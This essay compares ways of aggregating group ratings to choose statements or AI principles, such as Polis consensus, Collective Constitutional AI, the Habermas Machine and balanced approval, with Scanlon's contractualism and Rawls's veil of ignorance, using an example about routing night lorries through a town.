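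If Polis put the four supporters of A in one group and the fifth resident in another, A would score 100 per cent times zero, which is zero, and B would score 1. Polis adjusts for small numbers of votes, so the real gap would be narrower, but B would still win. This protects the fifth resident only because she has a group to herself. In a town of a thousand, Polis might find two groups of 500 that differ over taxes and schools. If ten people live beside the road, five in each group, and everyone else supports A, agreement is 99 per cent in both groups and A scores 0.98. Polis groups people by how they vote across all the comments, and those groups need not match who would bear the burden of a particular proposal.

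The AI company Anthropic used Polis to choose principles for training a language model. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the company and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative of US adults, to "help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own. Anthropic then kept the statements that passed a consensus threshold in both opinion groups that Polis found.

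*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports group scores, which it calls group-aware consensus, for the 275 statements that participants submitted. The scores averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.04 to 0.96. The researchers selected the highest-scoring statements, up to a total of 95 different ideas, which produced an effective threshold of 0.723. That threshold resulted from the number of ideas, not from a prior judgement about how much agreement a principle needs.

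With two groups, a score of 0.723 corresponds to about 85 per cent agreement in each. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, since principles chosen by most participants would govern. This description understates the requirement for support in both groups, which is stricter than a simple majority. But it is accurate for individuals, because a person outvoted within their own group has no further protection. *Collective Constitutional AI* also measures how evenly people split on each statement, and concludes that participants mostly agreed about how a chatbot should behave. A group-based rule makes less difference when people mostly agree.

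Connor objects to the word "consensus" for what Polis finds. She reports that Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city, gave up on Polis after one trial. He saw "no substantive connections between the statements" it had identified as consensus. Connor explains that Polis works from voting patterns, not the meaning of the comments. The makers of Polis have since experimented with having Claude, Anthropic's language model, write new comments that are likely to win consensus. A statement written for that purpose would read more coherently than a list of popular comments, but people would still need to vote on it.

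### Equal approval from opposing sides

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose a related standard for how AI systems answer political questions. They divide people by their position on the issue. On abortion, for example, one side thinks it should be legal in all or most cases and the other thinks it should be illegal. Each side's approval of an answer is a score from 0 to 1. They first discard any answer if another answer gets more approval from one side and no less from the other. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides, which they call the point of maximum equal approval.

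In the town, the four supporters of A give it an average of 6.5, or 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the fifth resident gives it 0. Both sides give B 0.67. Neither statement scores higher with both sides, but the two sides rate B equally, so B wins. The fifth resident counts for as much as the other four together because she is a whole side. Stray and colleagues allow for other versions, including approval in proportion to each side's size, which would weaken her position.

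The researchers tested the idea on 20 divisive American issues, with 7,434 participants and 1,600 answers from AI models. Some answers took one side, some were the models' default responses, and some were balanced. The balanced answers gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence on the trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. They reached the point of maximum equal approval most often. The two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5 per cent on average, and was less than 10 per cent below each side's approval of answers written for it.

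The result is encouraging for anyone who wants an AI system that both sides trust. But participants approved a description of the dispute, and as with the record of the fifth resident's objection, that doesn't mean they agreed on the issue.

### Evidence on whether the rule matters

The ratings in the lorry example were chosen so that the rules would disagree, but in practice the rules may often agree. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, generated 19,657 simple scenarios with three groups and three proposals, and found that choosing by the sum of benefits and by their product gave different winners in only 0.8 per cent of them. The figure rose to 17 per cent when they drew the benefits at random from a wider range. In data from Moral Machine, an online experiment about what driverless cars should do in a crash, it was 0.7 per cent.

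Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between choosing drafts by the mean and by the minimum, and they also tested the geometric mean. They scored the participants' real ratings in all three ways. Drafts chosen by each rule should have scored best on that rule's own measure, but the article's appendix reports that no rule had this advantage. Only one of the nine comparisons differed from chance, and in it the drafts chosen by the mean had higher minimum scores than those chosen by the minimum. One such result among nine comparisons is not surprising.

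Bakker and colleagues think that choosing by the mean may already have raised the lowest ratings, so the other rules would add little. One of their examples shows how this could happen. Four people considered whether to ban smoking in the home. The main model's statement, which opposed a ban, got ratings of 5, 7, 3 and 7. Without the selection step, the same model produced a statement that supported a ban if children were present, and it got 4, 6, 2 and 4. All four people rated the first statement higher, including the one who wanted a complete ban, so any sensible rule would choose it.

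On divisive questions, the rate of unanimous support fell from 40.8 to 31.9 per cent when the researchers left out the step that selects drafts by predicted agreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* likewise attributes most of the Habermas Machine's high endorsement to its simulated election. So choosing drafts by members' predicted views seems to matter much more than which formula is used to choose them, at least for small groups of British participants and the models of 2022.

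No rule can choose a draft that the model never wrote, which may be another reason the formulas made so little difference. According to the same essay, the Habermas Machine had no special mechanism for varying its drafts beyond preventing exact duplicates. If all 16 drafts send lorries past the fifth resident's house, the minimum rule will pick the one she dislikes least.

Carter Blair and Kate Larson try to solve this in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* by applying the rule while the text is being written. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each participant, Blair and Larson give a language model that person's opinion and check how much probability it assigns to each possible next token. A token that is unlikely given the fifth resident's opinion lowers the continuation's score for her. A search then explores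 several continuations at once and keeps those whose lowest score for any participant is highest. The search has to look beyond the next token, because a system that considers only that token tends to choose vague, noncommittal words.

Blair and Larson measured success by perplexity, roughly how improbable a text is under a language model. They used the highest figure among the participants' models, so lower is better. Their best search averaged 2.87, against 6.35 for picking the best of four ordinary drafts and 15.69 for the original Habermas Machine's statements. These figures cover only three scenarios, and no human rated the statements. The search also optimised the same kind of score used to judge it, and the same language model computed both. Blair and Larson acknowledge that the Habermas Machine may have scored badly because a different model wrote its statements.

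Blair and Larson tested whether the scores reflect what people think, using data from 42 people who had each rated five statements about abortion. They found that the model's likelihoods correlated with the ratings, and more strongly when the model was given more of the person's opinion, but they describe the correlation as somewhat low even with the full opinion. They advise using the method's output as material for discussion, not as a binding decision, until researchers understand it better.

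The same work proposes drawing the statement by lottery instead. The lottery that maximises the product of everyone's expected benefit is in the core, which means that no subgroup could use its proportional share of the probability to arrange a lottery that some of its members would prefer and none would like less. If one treats the town's ratings as benefits, this lottery gives A about a one-in-three chance and B about two in three. The lottery is a fair compromise before the draw, but if A is drawn, the fifth resident still has the same lorries outside her window.

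### Whether people prefer the sum or the product

The formulas embody moral views, so one way to choose between them is to ask people which results seem right. Moore and colleagues asked American adults to imagine that their health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three equally large groups, and to pick the best compromise. The proposals would cut the cost of a medical visit, shorten the wait or the journey, or add years of life. In one scenario, a proposal saves two groups 101 dollars each and the third group 1 dollar, while another saves every group 51 dollars. The uneven proposal has the larger sum, 203 against 153, and the even one has the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201.

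When the product and sum rules favored different proposals, participants chose the one with the largest product in 116 to 165 of 216 responses, depending on which charts they saw, and the one with the largest sum in only 24 to 38. Random guessing would have produced about 72 for each. The preference for the product was weakest among participants who saw no charts. When both rules favored the same proposal, these participants chose it only slightly more often than chance, which suggests that many found the numbers hard to follow without charts.

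Participants preferred the product to the minimum as well. Earlier experiments by other researchers found that people favour the largest total over the best outcome for the worst-off. People seem to want to protect whoever does worst, but not if everyone else loses too much. A value of α around 1 fits that preference better than 0 or infinity.

The implications for group statements are less clear. Moore and colleagues told participants exactly how many dollars or days each group would gain, which made the groups easy to compare, but a rating of 6 has no such unit. The participants were also judging compromises between other people. Moore and colleagues call the product rule contractualist because it comes from a theory of bargaining, but it is not Scanlon's test. Under the product rule, enough moderate gains can outweigh one person's serious loss, as in the example of the town with eight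 supporters.

### Why the two towns score alike

All these rules use only ratings, rankings or votes, so two towns with the same ratings must get the same scores. Every figure in the table above stays the same for the town where the road runs through empty fields and the fifth resident is holding out for a payment.

An organiser who uses the mean or a head-to-head vote will choose A in both towns. A is right where the road is empty but wrong where it runs past a bedroom, assuming that B's share of the noise is bearable. An organiser who uses the geometric mean or the minimum will choose B in both, which protects the resident who would lose sleep but also rewards the one who is holding out for money. No value of α gives the right choice in both towns.

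Adding questions to the form may not help much. Stray and colleagues asked participants whether they approved of an answer and whether it was biased, fair, a good summary and inclusive of their own view. The responses correlated so strongly that all five questions gave similar results. A resident who wants to be paid could also easily tick "unfair".

Participants did write down their reasons. The one who wanted a complete smoking ban explained that smoking puts a lot of pressure on health services. The reward model that Bakker and colleagues trained takes such opinions as input, but turns each into a single predicted score before the formula is applied. Stray and colleagues collected 29,736 written comments on the AI answers and analysed them separately from the approval scores. To find out which town they were in, the organisers would have to read what the fifth resident wrote and check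 it against a map.

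## When rejection is reasonable, and why ratings do not show it

An organiser who has read the fifth resident's reasons and looked at the map still has to decide whether her objection is strong enough to defeat statement A, which sends every night lorry down one road. Scanlon's test gives a way to decide without using her rating.

### The test as a procedure

The version in Scanlon's 1998 book, as Suikkanen reconstructs it, comes down to five steps.

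1. State the principle that would permit the action, and the other principles that could govern the same kind of situation.
2. Work out how people would live if everyone accepted the principle, and identify the different positions, or "standpoints", they would occupy.
3. For each standpoint, state what would make that life worse to live. These burdens are the complaints against the principle.
4. Repeat the second and third steps for every alternative.
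5. Take the most serious complaint against each principle and compare them two at a time. A person can reasonably reject a principle if her complaint against it is stronger than anyone's complaint against some alternative.

Politika gives a simple case. Peter and James have both had an accident, Peter's injuries are worse, and each wants the rescuers to come to him first. Peter could reasonably reject a principle that let them start with James, because waiting would harm him more than it would harm James. James would have to wait longer under a principle that put the most urgent case first, but he could not reasonably reject it.

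Scanlon no longer accepts the fifth step in its strict form. He now thinks that someone deciding whether to reject a principle has to consider the reasons of everyone on the other side, not only the strongest one. The change matters most when large groups have complaints, so the five steps are still a fair guide for a town of five.

The first step is harder than it seems, because a statement is not a principle. For Scanlon, a principle is a claim that certain reasons are enough to justify acting in a certain way in certain circumstances. Statement A specifies where the lorries go but gives no reason for sending them there. The town might send them past one house because the other residents want quiet, or because every other street crosses a bridge too weak to carry them. The fifth resident might be able to reasonably reject a principle based on the first reason but not one based on the second,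 and the four people who endorsed A may not all have had the same principle in mind.

Principles also have exceptions. A promise normally settles what a person must do, but Scanlon thinks a person may break one if that is the only way to help someone in serious need. The person in need could reasonably reject a principle without that exception. People could also reasonably reject a principle that let anyone break a promise whenever a third party stood to gain slightly more, because promises would then be worthless. Scanlon does not think anyone can specify in the abstract how serious the need must be. Similarly, a town could have good reason to send lorries past the bedroom for a week while workmen repair the other streets, but not for ten years, even if it could not name the week when this became unacceptable.

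The second step concerns life under a principle that everyone accepts, which can differ greatly from the effect of a single act. One lorry on one night is a small nuisance, but a principle that permits lorries every night can deprive somebody of years of sleep, and Scanlon counts the whole burden on that person. He also counts security, the confidence that certain things will not happen to you. The four supporters of A rated a plan they knew would spare them, but if people generally accepted the principle behind it, the town could choose any of their houses for its next nuisance.

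Security is also central to Scanlon's answer to an objection by Derek Parfit. In Parfit's example, Grey could give White one of his organs, which would cost Grey a few years of life and give White many more. If we compare only what each man stands to lose, White has the stronger complaint and Grey seems obliged to give up the organ, which most people do not believe. Scanlon replies that this comparison leaves out what life would be like under such a principle. Nobody could count on keeping their organs, including White, who would have his new one only until somebody else could benefit from it more. Scanlon thinks this weakens White's complaint so much that White cannot reasonably reject a principle that lets Grey keep the organ, though Scanlon admits that others may disagree.

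### The two towns

The ratings were the same in both versions of the freight example. The steps give different results because the complaints are different.

| Step | Road past a bedroom | Road through empty fields |
|---|---|---|
| Principle behind A | A town may send all its night lorries past one household to keep the other streets quiet. | A town may send its night lorries round by a road where nobody lives. |
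| Most serious complaint against A | The person beside the road loses sleep every night, and no household can be sure it will not be next. | The drivers have a slightly longer journey. |
| Most serious complaint against B | Each household hears a share of the lorries. | Each household hears a share of the lorries, although the town could have spared them all. |
| Verdict between A and B | The resident beside the road can reasonably reject A. | Any of the residents can reasonably reject B. |

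The first verdict again depends on B's share of the noise being bearable. The table omits the fifth resident's hope of a payment in the second town because that hope is not a complaint. The table does include the drivers, although they received no form.

Both verdicts are provisional, because the test covers every alternative and the residents rated only two. A third plan for the first town might send the lorries down the one road and use a small local tax to soundproof the house beside it. If the soundproofing worked, nobody would lose much sleep, and each household would pay a few pounds a year. Any of the five could then reasonably reject B, because the noise would give each of them a more serious complaint against B than anyone had against the third plan. B would still have the 100 per cent endorsement it received when A was the only other choice.

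### Which reasons count as complaints

Politika lists three limits on the objections that enter the test: they must be personal, individual and generic. A personal objection concerns how a principle would affect somebody's life. Someone who opposes the road through the fields because it would disturb nesting owls may have an excellent reason, but it is not a personal objection. Scanlon thinks that what happens to animals gives people moral reasons outside the part of morality that contractualism describes. So a plan that no one could reasonably reject may still be one that the town ought to change.

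An individual objection is one a person makes on her own behalf, so she cannot add her neighbours' lost sleep to her own. A generic objection is one that anybody in the same position would have, whatever their aims or preferences. Suikkanen's examples include bodily harm and being unable to rely on other people's assurances. A resident whose illness makes broken sleep dangerous has a generic objection to diesel engines, since anyone with that illness would share it, but a resident who finds the engines ugly does not. The organiser therefore has to describe positions in enough detail to include the illness, but not so much that every private taste becomes its own position.

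A complaint need not be about well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a principle that assigns burdens by race with one that assigns the same burdens at random. The person who loses out under the first has a further complaint about how the principle treats her. If the town chose the house beside the road because of who lived there, the lorries would be no louder than if it had drawn lots, but the resident would have a much stronger case against the plan. She might still rate both plans at 1, in which case her ratings would not show the difference.

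Residents may also appeal to moral rules that are not in question. If the council had promised the fifth resident a quiet street when she bought the house, she could cite the promise, because nobody is disputing that councils should keep their promises. According to Suikkanen, we can also apply the test to the rule about promises, but only by holding some other rules fixed.

Scanlon also thinks that the strength of a complaint does not always match the size of the loss. He is inclined to agree with Parfit that a person may have a stronger reason to want relief the worse off she would otherwise be. The same lorries could then give a stronger complaint to someone whose house already stands beside a railway, but a seven-point form does not record such circumstances.

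The residents' aim also affects the result. Each must want principles that others with the same aim could not reasonably reject, so the fifth resident has to consider what her preferred plan would do to her neighbours, and they have to consider what A would do to her before they object to B. Tessler and colleagues asked participants whether they personally agreed with a statement, a question someone could answer honestly without thinking about anyone else.

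### Endorsing what one could reasonably reject

Scanlon asks which principles no one could reasonably reject, rather than which ones everyone could reasonably accept. Politika reports that he chose this wording because a person inclined to put others first may not be unreasonable in accepting a principle that requires her to sacrifice some of her legitimate interests. It may still be wrong for others to take advantage of her.

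The two formulas give different results for the resident who has always given way to her neighbours. She could reasonably accept statement A, since generosity is not unreasonable. If the others could reasonably accept it too, A would pass a test of reasonable acceptance. But she could also reasonably reject A, because her complaint against it is stronger than anyone's complaint against B, so A fails the test of reasonable rejection. This argument goes further than the earlier point about actual acceptance because it holds even if she is well informed and has thought carefully. Anyone in her position has an interest in sleeping through the night, even if she does not care about it herself.

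People could still choose to make sacrifices if a town adopted a different principle, under which it may send its lorries past a household that has freely offered to put up with them. Perhaps nobody could reasonably reject that principle. The household's offer would then matter because the principle requires it. The council would need to know that the household had really made the offer, and a rating of 7 on a form about lorry routes is weak evidence of that.

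Lack of information can also lead people to endorse a plan they could reasonably reject. The fifth resident might not know that the lorries start at three in the morning, or she might know this but not know that soundproofing was possible. Ignorance of alternatives is probably more common when a language model writes the drafts, because members can compare only the drafts they see.

Resignation is different, because a resigned resident may know everything relevant. She expects the lorries to come whatever she writes, so she gives a 5 to avoid an argument. Another resident may give a 5 because she works for a neighbour who owns the haulage firm and wants the road. Keeping the ratings secret would help the employee, but not the resident who has given up.

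Scanlon's formula requires informed and unforced agreement, which rules out some of this. But those conditions apply to the imagined agreement in the test, and organisers cannot assume that the people who filled in the forms met them. Politika also points out that the neighbours lose something when they rely on such acceptance. They may all get along, but they are not treating her in a way they could justify to her, even though she stays silent.

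### Refusing what one could not reasonably reject

The holdout in the second town refuses as a bargaining move, but people also refuse fair plans without any such calculation, perhaps most often because they are biased in their own favour. A resident of the first town might rate B at 1 because it brings some lorries down his street. He has a genuine complaint, as James did after the accident, and he may describe it accurately. He is unreasonable only in failing to see that the woman beside the road would have a stronger complaint against A. A resident who opposes a route because he dislikes the drivers' nationality has no such complaint, because the route takes nothing from him that could count as one.

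Some people refuse because of the wording. A resident may be content with the route but dislike a sentence in the draft about lorries being vital to the town's prosperity. Rewording it could win her over without changing anyone's burdens. But the organiser should read such objections before treating them as matters of style. If the draft said that the lorries would go "where they matter least", a resident there could reasonably object to what that implied about her.

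Moral disagreement is harder to classify. One of the four residents on the quiet streets might rate A at 1 because she thinks it wrong to put the whole burden on one neighbour. She would be right about A, but she would live comfortably under it, so she has no complaint of her own. Contractualists have to exclude her belief that A is wrong, since they are trying to establish whether it is. An endorsement rate includes that belief, so two ratings of 1 might record one person's burden and another's opinion about it, and the same burden would lower the rate twice.

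### Whether "reasonable" does all the work

To sort refusals this way, an organiser has to know which are reasonable. Critics have long suspected that judging a refusal "reasonable" already relies on the moral verdict that the test is supposed to produce.

The simplest version of the objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, starts from the idea that anyone can reasonably reject a principle that permits wrong actions. Someone applying the test would then have to know already which actions are wrong, and so would not need the test. The usual reply is that "because it is wrong" cannot be a complaint. A resident can complain about losing sleep, but wrongness is a conclusion reached by comparing what would happen to her with what would happen to other people.

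The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought this explanation was backwards, and that people would agree to forbid certain conduct because it is plainly wrong. Suikkanen replies that Scanlon set out to explain wrongness without presupposing it, and cannot be required to give up that aim. This reply does not settle whether Scanlon's explanation is better than its rivals.

Simon Blackburn objects that the test adds nothing. If a principle is unacceptable because it leads to vast inequalities of wealth, he asks, why not say that the inequalities make it wrong and leave out the hypothetical agreement? In the same way, one could say that statement A is wrong because it keeps a woman awake. But keeping her awake would not always be wrong. If the only other road ran past a hospital ward, the town might be justified in sending the lorries past her window, even though she would lose just as much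 sleep. Whether it is wrong therefore depends on how her burden compares with other people's. Blackburn could accept this and still compare the burdens directly, without mentioning rejection, and an organiser who did so would probably choose the same routes.

Brad Hooker's objection bears most directly on the word "reasonable". He argues that if only people with certain moral priorities count as reasonable, the test assumes those priorities and then produces them as results. Suikkanen illustrates the problem using the distinction between killing someone and letting someone die. If everyone in the test has to accept that the distinction matters, nobody will be able to reject a principle that relies on it, and the test will not have justified the distinction. Darwall, in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, raises a related question. He quotes Scanlon's 1982 claim that a person could reasonably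 reject a form of argument that "gave his well-being no weight", and asks what makes something a ground for reasonable rejection.

Scanlon replies that the word "reasonable" has no moral content by itself. An action is reasonable for someone when she has sufficient reason to do it, given some range of considerations. For example, we can call someone unreasonable for refusing to believe what the available evidence clearly supports without criticizing her morally. When we use the word as a moral criticism, the moral content comes from our assumptions about which reasons matter and how much. In the contractualist test, the relevant considerations are each person's reasons for wanting or not wanting to live under a principle, together with everyone else's corresponding reasons.

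Scanlon accepts that the requirement to consider everyone, and to treat similar reasons as equally important whoever has them, is plausibly a moral condition. He thinks this would be a problem only if he defended the requirement by claiming that people are morally entitled to such treatment, because the theory is meant to explain why anyone should care about moral claims. He defends it instead as an appealing way to live with other people. If someone complains about a principle, you can tell her that it takes her reasons as seriously as anyone else's. Similarly, Grey cannot simply say that he has a right to his organs, because White could ask what a right is and why it should matter to him.

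This is a good answer to the charge of strict circularity, but Scanlon concedes that whether an interest is relevant to a decision at all is broadly a moral question, and that contractualism may not always be able to answer it. He also worries that judgements about whether a reason is sufficient are often less clear than the conclusions they are meant to explain. For example, it seems obvious that Grey may keep his organ, but much less obvious how to weigh the security of keeping one's organs against the chance of receiving one.

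So Hooker is right that anyone running the test has to make judgements with some moral content, even if that content does not come from the word "reasonable". In a town, that person may also have an interest in the outcome. A councillor who wants the lorries off the high street, for example, will find it easy to classify the fifth resident's complaint as a matter of taste.

### What a rating is evidence of

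That danger is one reason to keep collecting ratings. The third step of the test depends on facts that residents usually know best, such as whether someone sleeps at the front of the house or works nights. Residents can report a burden on a form without first persuading an official that it matters. If everyone beside the proposed road rates A at 1, a councillor will find it hard to argue that the noise is trivial.

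People know much less about other people's burdens than about their own. The four supporters of A can say accurately that it would give them quiet nights, but they may have no idea how loud it is beside the road. Even if all five people rate honestly, each is reporting only on their own life, and someone still has to compare the reports.

Even a resident who understood everyone's position would be choosing for herself. Scanlon reached this point while looking for reassurance that weighing reasons need not be a moral judgement. Each person is both a potential organ donor and a potential recipient, so he considered whether the question might come down to what would be prudent for one person. He concluded that the two questions can have different answers. One person might sensibly give up the security of her own organs in return for a claim on other people's, and another might just as sensibly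 refuse. The first person's reason is good enough for her own choice, but it may not be good enough for "legislating for all", because other people have reason to want to make that choice themselves.

The same applies to the lorries. One of the four supporters might be happy to live beside the noisy road if the rent were low enough, and would give A a 7 even if the house were his. That rating would be honest, informed and free, but the woman who lives there now could still reasonably reject A.

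Ratings are also more useful for finding some mistakes than others. An organiser who sees a 1 has an obvious reason to ask what is wrong, and so has a fair chance of discovering a holdout or a badly worded sentence. But a resident who has given up and answers 7 may never be asked why. The organiser could put follow-up questions to people who gave high ratings as well as those who gave low ones.

| What may lie behind the rating | Typical rating | A question that might reveal it |
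|---|---|---|
| Self-sacrifice | High | Would you want the town to ask this of anyone else who lived here? |
| Ignorance | High | Would you give the same rating after a night beside the road, or after seeing the other plans? |
| Resignation | High | What would you choose if nothing had been decided yet? |
| Pressure | High | Would you give the same rating if nobody could find out? |
| Bias | Low | What would you say to the person who would bear the burden instead? |
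| Bargaining | Low | Would you still object if payments were impossible? |
| Dislike of the wording | Low | Which words would you change, and would you then agree? |

These questions would miss some people. A resident who is used to giving way may do so again when asked, and a holdout can invent a sensitivity to noise. The organiser could check the holdout's story against the map. To find the resident who gives way, the organiser would have to start with the map and visit everyone who lives beside the road, whatever rating they had given.

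## Hypothetical agreement in Rawls and real discourse in Habermas

The organiser has to visit the houses beside the road because each rating reflects one resident's position, temperament and information. Rawls and Habermas both seek everyone's agreement, but instead of counting approvals they would change the conditions under which people agree, so that less checking would be needed afterwards. Rawls imagines people who do not know which position is theirs. Habermas wants everyone affected by a rule to argue about it until the same reasons convince them all.

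### Why everyone agrees behind the veil

The parties in Rawls's original position know many general facts about economics, politics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, values, attitude to risk or generation. Because they are equally rational and similarly situated, each is "convinced by the same arguments", as Rawls (1971) puts it in *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls can therefore follow the reasoning of just one party, picked at random. If she prefers one conception of justice to another after due reflection, so do all the others.

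Unanimity thus follows from how Rawls describes the parties, so agreement among a hundred of them would be no better evidence than the judgment of one. When all five residents rate statement B at 5, by contrast, their agreement is a finding, because they could have disagreed.

The veil also removes any basis for bargaining. Rawls imagines a party who threatens to hold out until the others accept principles that favour him, and asks how he would know which principles those are. Behind the veil, the resident who wanted a payment for the road through the fields could not make her threat, and the four people on the quiet streets could not form an alliance against the fifth.

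The parties in Rawls's original position choose from a list rather than writing their own proposals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the list contains conceptions of justice from the history of political philosophy, and the parties compare them two at a time and agree on the one that survives. The Habermas Machine also compares drafts in pairs, but its members can disagree on every pair, so its voting rule has to handle cycles.

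Some critics, including the philosophers Jean Hampton and David Gauthier, object that there is no real contract if one person's reasoning settles the matter. The encyclopedia replies that not every agreement is a trade. Friends or members of a religious association may pledge themselves to shared principles, each on condition that the others do the same. Rawls's parties make this kind of pledge and cannot renegotiate it once they know who they are. Each must therefore choose principles she expects to keep willingly, even if she turns out to be in the worst position. Rawls calls the difficulty of keeping such a pledge the "strains of commitment".

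Rawls warned that our intuitions about dividing particular goods among people we know may be a poor guide to designing institutions, which are the subject of his theory. Choosing the lorry route is closer to dividing particular goods, so the town example can illustrate his reasoning but cannot test his theory.

### The difference principle and Harsanyi's alternative

Rawls argues that the parties would give first priority to equal basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the vote, and then to fair equality of opportunity. The difference principle comes third and allows inequalities in income, wealth and authority only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible.

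Suppose a society has three classes of equal size, and that different institutions would give them these yearly incomes, in thousands of pounds.

| Institutions | Poorest class | Middle class | Richest class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Highest minimum | 14 | 18 | 28 | 20 |
| Highest average | 8 | 25 | 45 | 26 |

A party who does not know her class cannot expect more than an equal share and has no reason to accept less, so equal shares are the natural starting point. But Rawls assumes that the parties do not envy one another, so if higher pay for some people makes the economy productive enough to raise the poorest class from 10 to 14, none of them has a reason to insist on equality. In Rawls's example, the better prospects of entrepreneurs might encourage them to do things that improve the prospects of unskilled workers. He leaves open whether this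 is true, but says that someone defending the inequality would have to show something like it.

The institutions with the highest average would leave the poorest class with 8, less than under equal shares, so that the other two could have more. Rawls (1999) rejects this kind of trade on the first page of the opening chapter of *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition), denying that a larger sum of advantages for many can outweigh sacrifices imposed on a few. He also argues from the original position that the poorest would find it very hard to support such a society willingly. They would know that its public principles justified their losses by other people's gains, which would damage their self-respect.

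Rawls appeals to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, but he thinks it is rational only in unusual circumstances. The chooser must have little or no basis for estimating probabilities, the option that maximin selects must guarantee her something she can live with, and the other options must have outcomes she could not accept. He later said that the first of these conditions mattered least. Readers often equate maximin with the difference principle, but according to the encyclopedia, Rawls uses it mainly to defend the basic liberties and fair opportunity against utilitarianism. Maximin does not decide between the difference principle and a rival conception that also guarantees the basic liberties, fair opportunity and a minimum income, so the case for the difference principle over such a rival has to rest on other arguments.

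The economist John Harsanyi reached a different conclusion from a similar starting point. Rawls credits a 1953 article by Harsanyi with the closest earlier statement of the veil of ignorance that he knew. Harsanyi argued that someone with no idea which position she will occupy should treat all of them as equally likely and choose the highest expected utility. With *n* positions, each has a probability of 1/*n*, so her expected utility is

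$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

This is the average utility of the society, so Harsanyi's chooser adopts the principle of average utility.

In the table she would choose the row with the highest average income if each extra pound were worth the same to her. It probably isn't, and Harsanyi can allow for this in the utilities. The formula with α that Bakker and colleagues used to combine ratings can also be read here as giving the certain income that a person with a constant degree of risk aversion α would accept in place of an equal chance of each position. At α = 1 the third row is still better than the second, by 20.8 to 19.2. At α = 2 the second row is better, by 18.4 to 16.0. A chooser who always considered only the poorest class would have to be infinitely averse to risk.

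Maximin seems absurd in ordinary decisions. Rawls gives an example in which one option pays either 0 or *n* and the other pays either 1/*n* or 1. If *n* is a thousand, maximin recommends giving up a chance of 1,000 to avoid the risk of getting nothing instead of a thousandth. The encyclopedia replies on his behalf that this might be sensible if someone needed the thousandth to stay alive. The parties face a similarly grave choice, because they decide once and for everyone how they will live. They need not be timid, since even a person who loves risk could end up in a repressive society that forbids gambling, and so has reason to secure her liberties first.

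Rawls's reply is convincing for freedom of conscience, since people with sincere convictions do not risk the right to practise them for a chance of more money. It is less convincing for income above a decent minimum. In the town, each resident behind a veil would have a one-in-five chance of living beside the road under statement A. If the ratings were utilities, Harsanyi's chooser would take that chance, because A's mean of 5.4 is higher than B's 5.0. A follower of Rawls would first ask whether anyone could live with the noise in that bedroom.

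### Whom the "Rawlsian" minimum rule protects

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), criticises the work of Bakker and colleagues on other grounds but follows them in calling the minimum rule Rawlsian, describing a "Rawlsian logic" that maximises expected agreement for the most dissenting member. Rawls, however, is concerned with the person who has the worst prospects in life, who may not be the one who agrees least.

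Suppose one draft would soundproof the house beside the road and pay for it with a small tax on the largest property in town. The owner of that property, the richest person in town, rates the draft 2, and the other four residents rate it 6. A second draft leaves the house as it is. The owner rates this one 6, three neighbours rate it 5, and the fifth resident, who expects little from the council, rates it 4. The lowest rating is 2 for the first draft and 4 for the second, so under the minimum rule the second draft wins and the owner avoids the tax.

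Rawls introduces the veil of ignorance with a very similar case. A man who knew he was wealthy might find it rational to propose that welfare taxes be considered unjust, and if he knew he was poor, he would probably propose the opposite. The minimum rule admits the kind of proposals that the veil is meant to exclude, and gives the most influence to whoever objects most.

Rawls also measures how well off people are by their share of primary goods, which are useful whatever a person wants from life and include liberties, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. He compares representative people in different social positions, not named individuals, and he does not allow economic gains to compensate for lost liberties. An organiser who replaced each rating with an estimate of the burden on each household would be closer to his concern for the worst off, but a draft that denied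 somebody the vote could still do well on those estimates.

### People who chose without knowing their position

Researchers can reproduce part of Rawls's thought experiment with real participants. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, asked people to choose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group. They ran five studies with a total of 2,508 participants, whose payments depended on the results.

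In the game version, members of a group gathered wood from separate fields, some full of trees and others sparse. The assistant could follow a principle of maximising the group's total harvest, which meant working mostly in the dense fields, or one of helping the worst-off members. Some participants knew their position when they chose a principle, and others did not.

Participants who did not know their positions chose to help the worst off more often, and they mentioned fairness more often, without prompting, when explaining their choice. Neither their attitudes to risk nor their political views adequately explained the difference. The researchers later told them their positions and let them choose again. People who had first chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their choice, even when changing it would have served their interests.

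The second choice is probably the most interesting result for a contractualist, because it resembles the strains of commitment on a small scale. The findings on risk also suggest that people were not simply insuring themselves. But participants knew their own values and politics, which Rawls's parties do not, and they could lose only part of a payment for playing a game. The veil hid only one fact from them, and they did not all choose alike, so the result is still a percentage.

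A town could borrow the method by asking residents how it should choose routes for night lorries before engineers name the possible roads. Once the roads were named, residents would know which answer suited them.

### Dworkin's objection

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1977 that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He imagined owning a painting that he would have sold for 100 dollars on Monday because he did not know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A court could not fairly make him sell it for 100 dollars on Wednesday just because he would have agreed to that price on Monday. The council likewise cannot tell a resident who opposes statement B that he has already consented to it behind a veil of ignorance.

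In the encyclopedia's account, Rawls's original position helps people work out what follows from convictions they already hold, and it imposes no new obligations. Rawls says that its conditions are ones "that we do in fact accept", or that philosophical reflection might persuade us to accept. Each condition represents a judgement about which reasons are relevant. For example, the parties do not know their class because a person's class is not a good reason for adopting principles that favour it.

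The council could therefore argue that if the resident prefers A only because he happens not to live beside the road, he would not accept that kind of reason from anyone else. He might reply that the council has left out something important, such as a hospital on his street.

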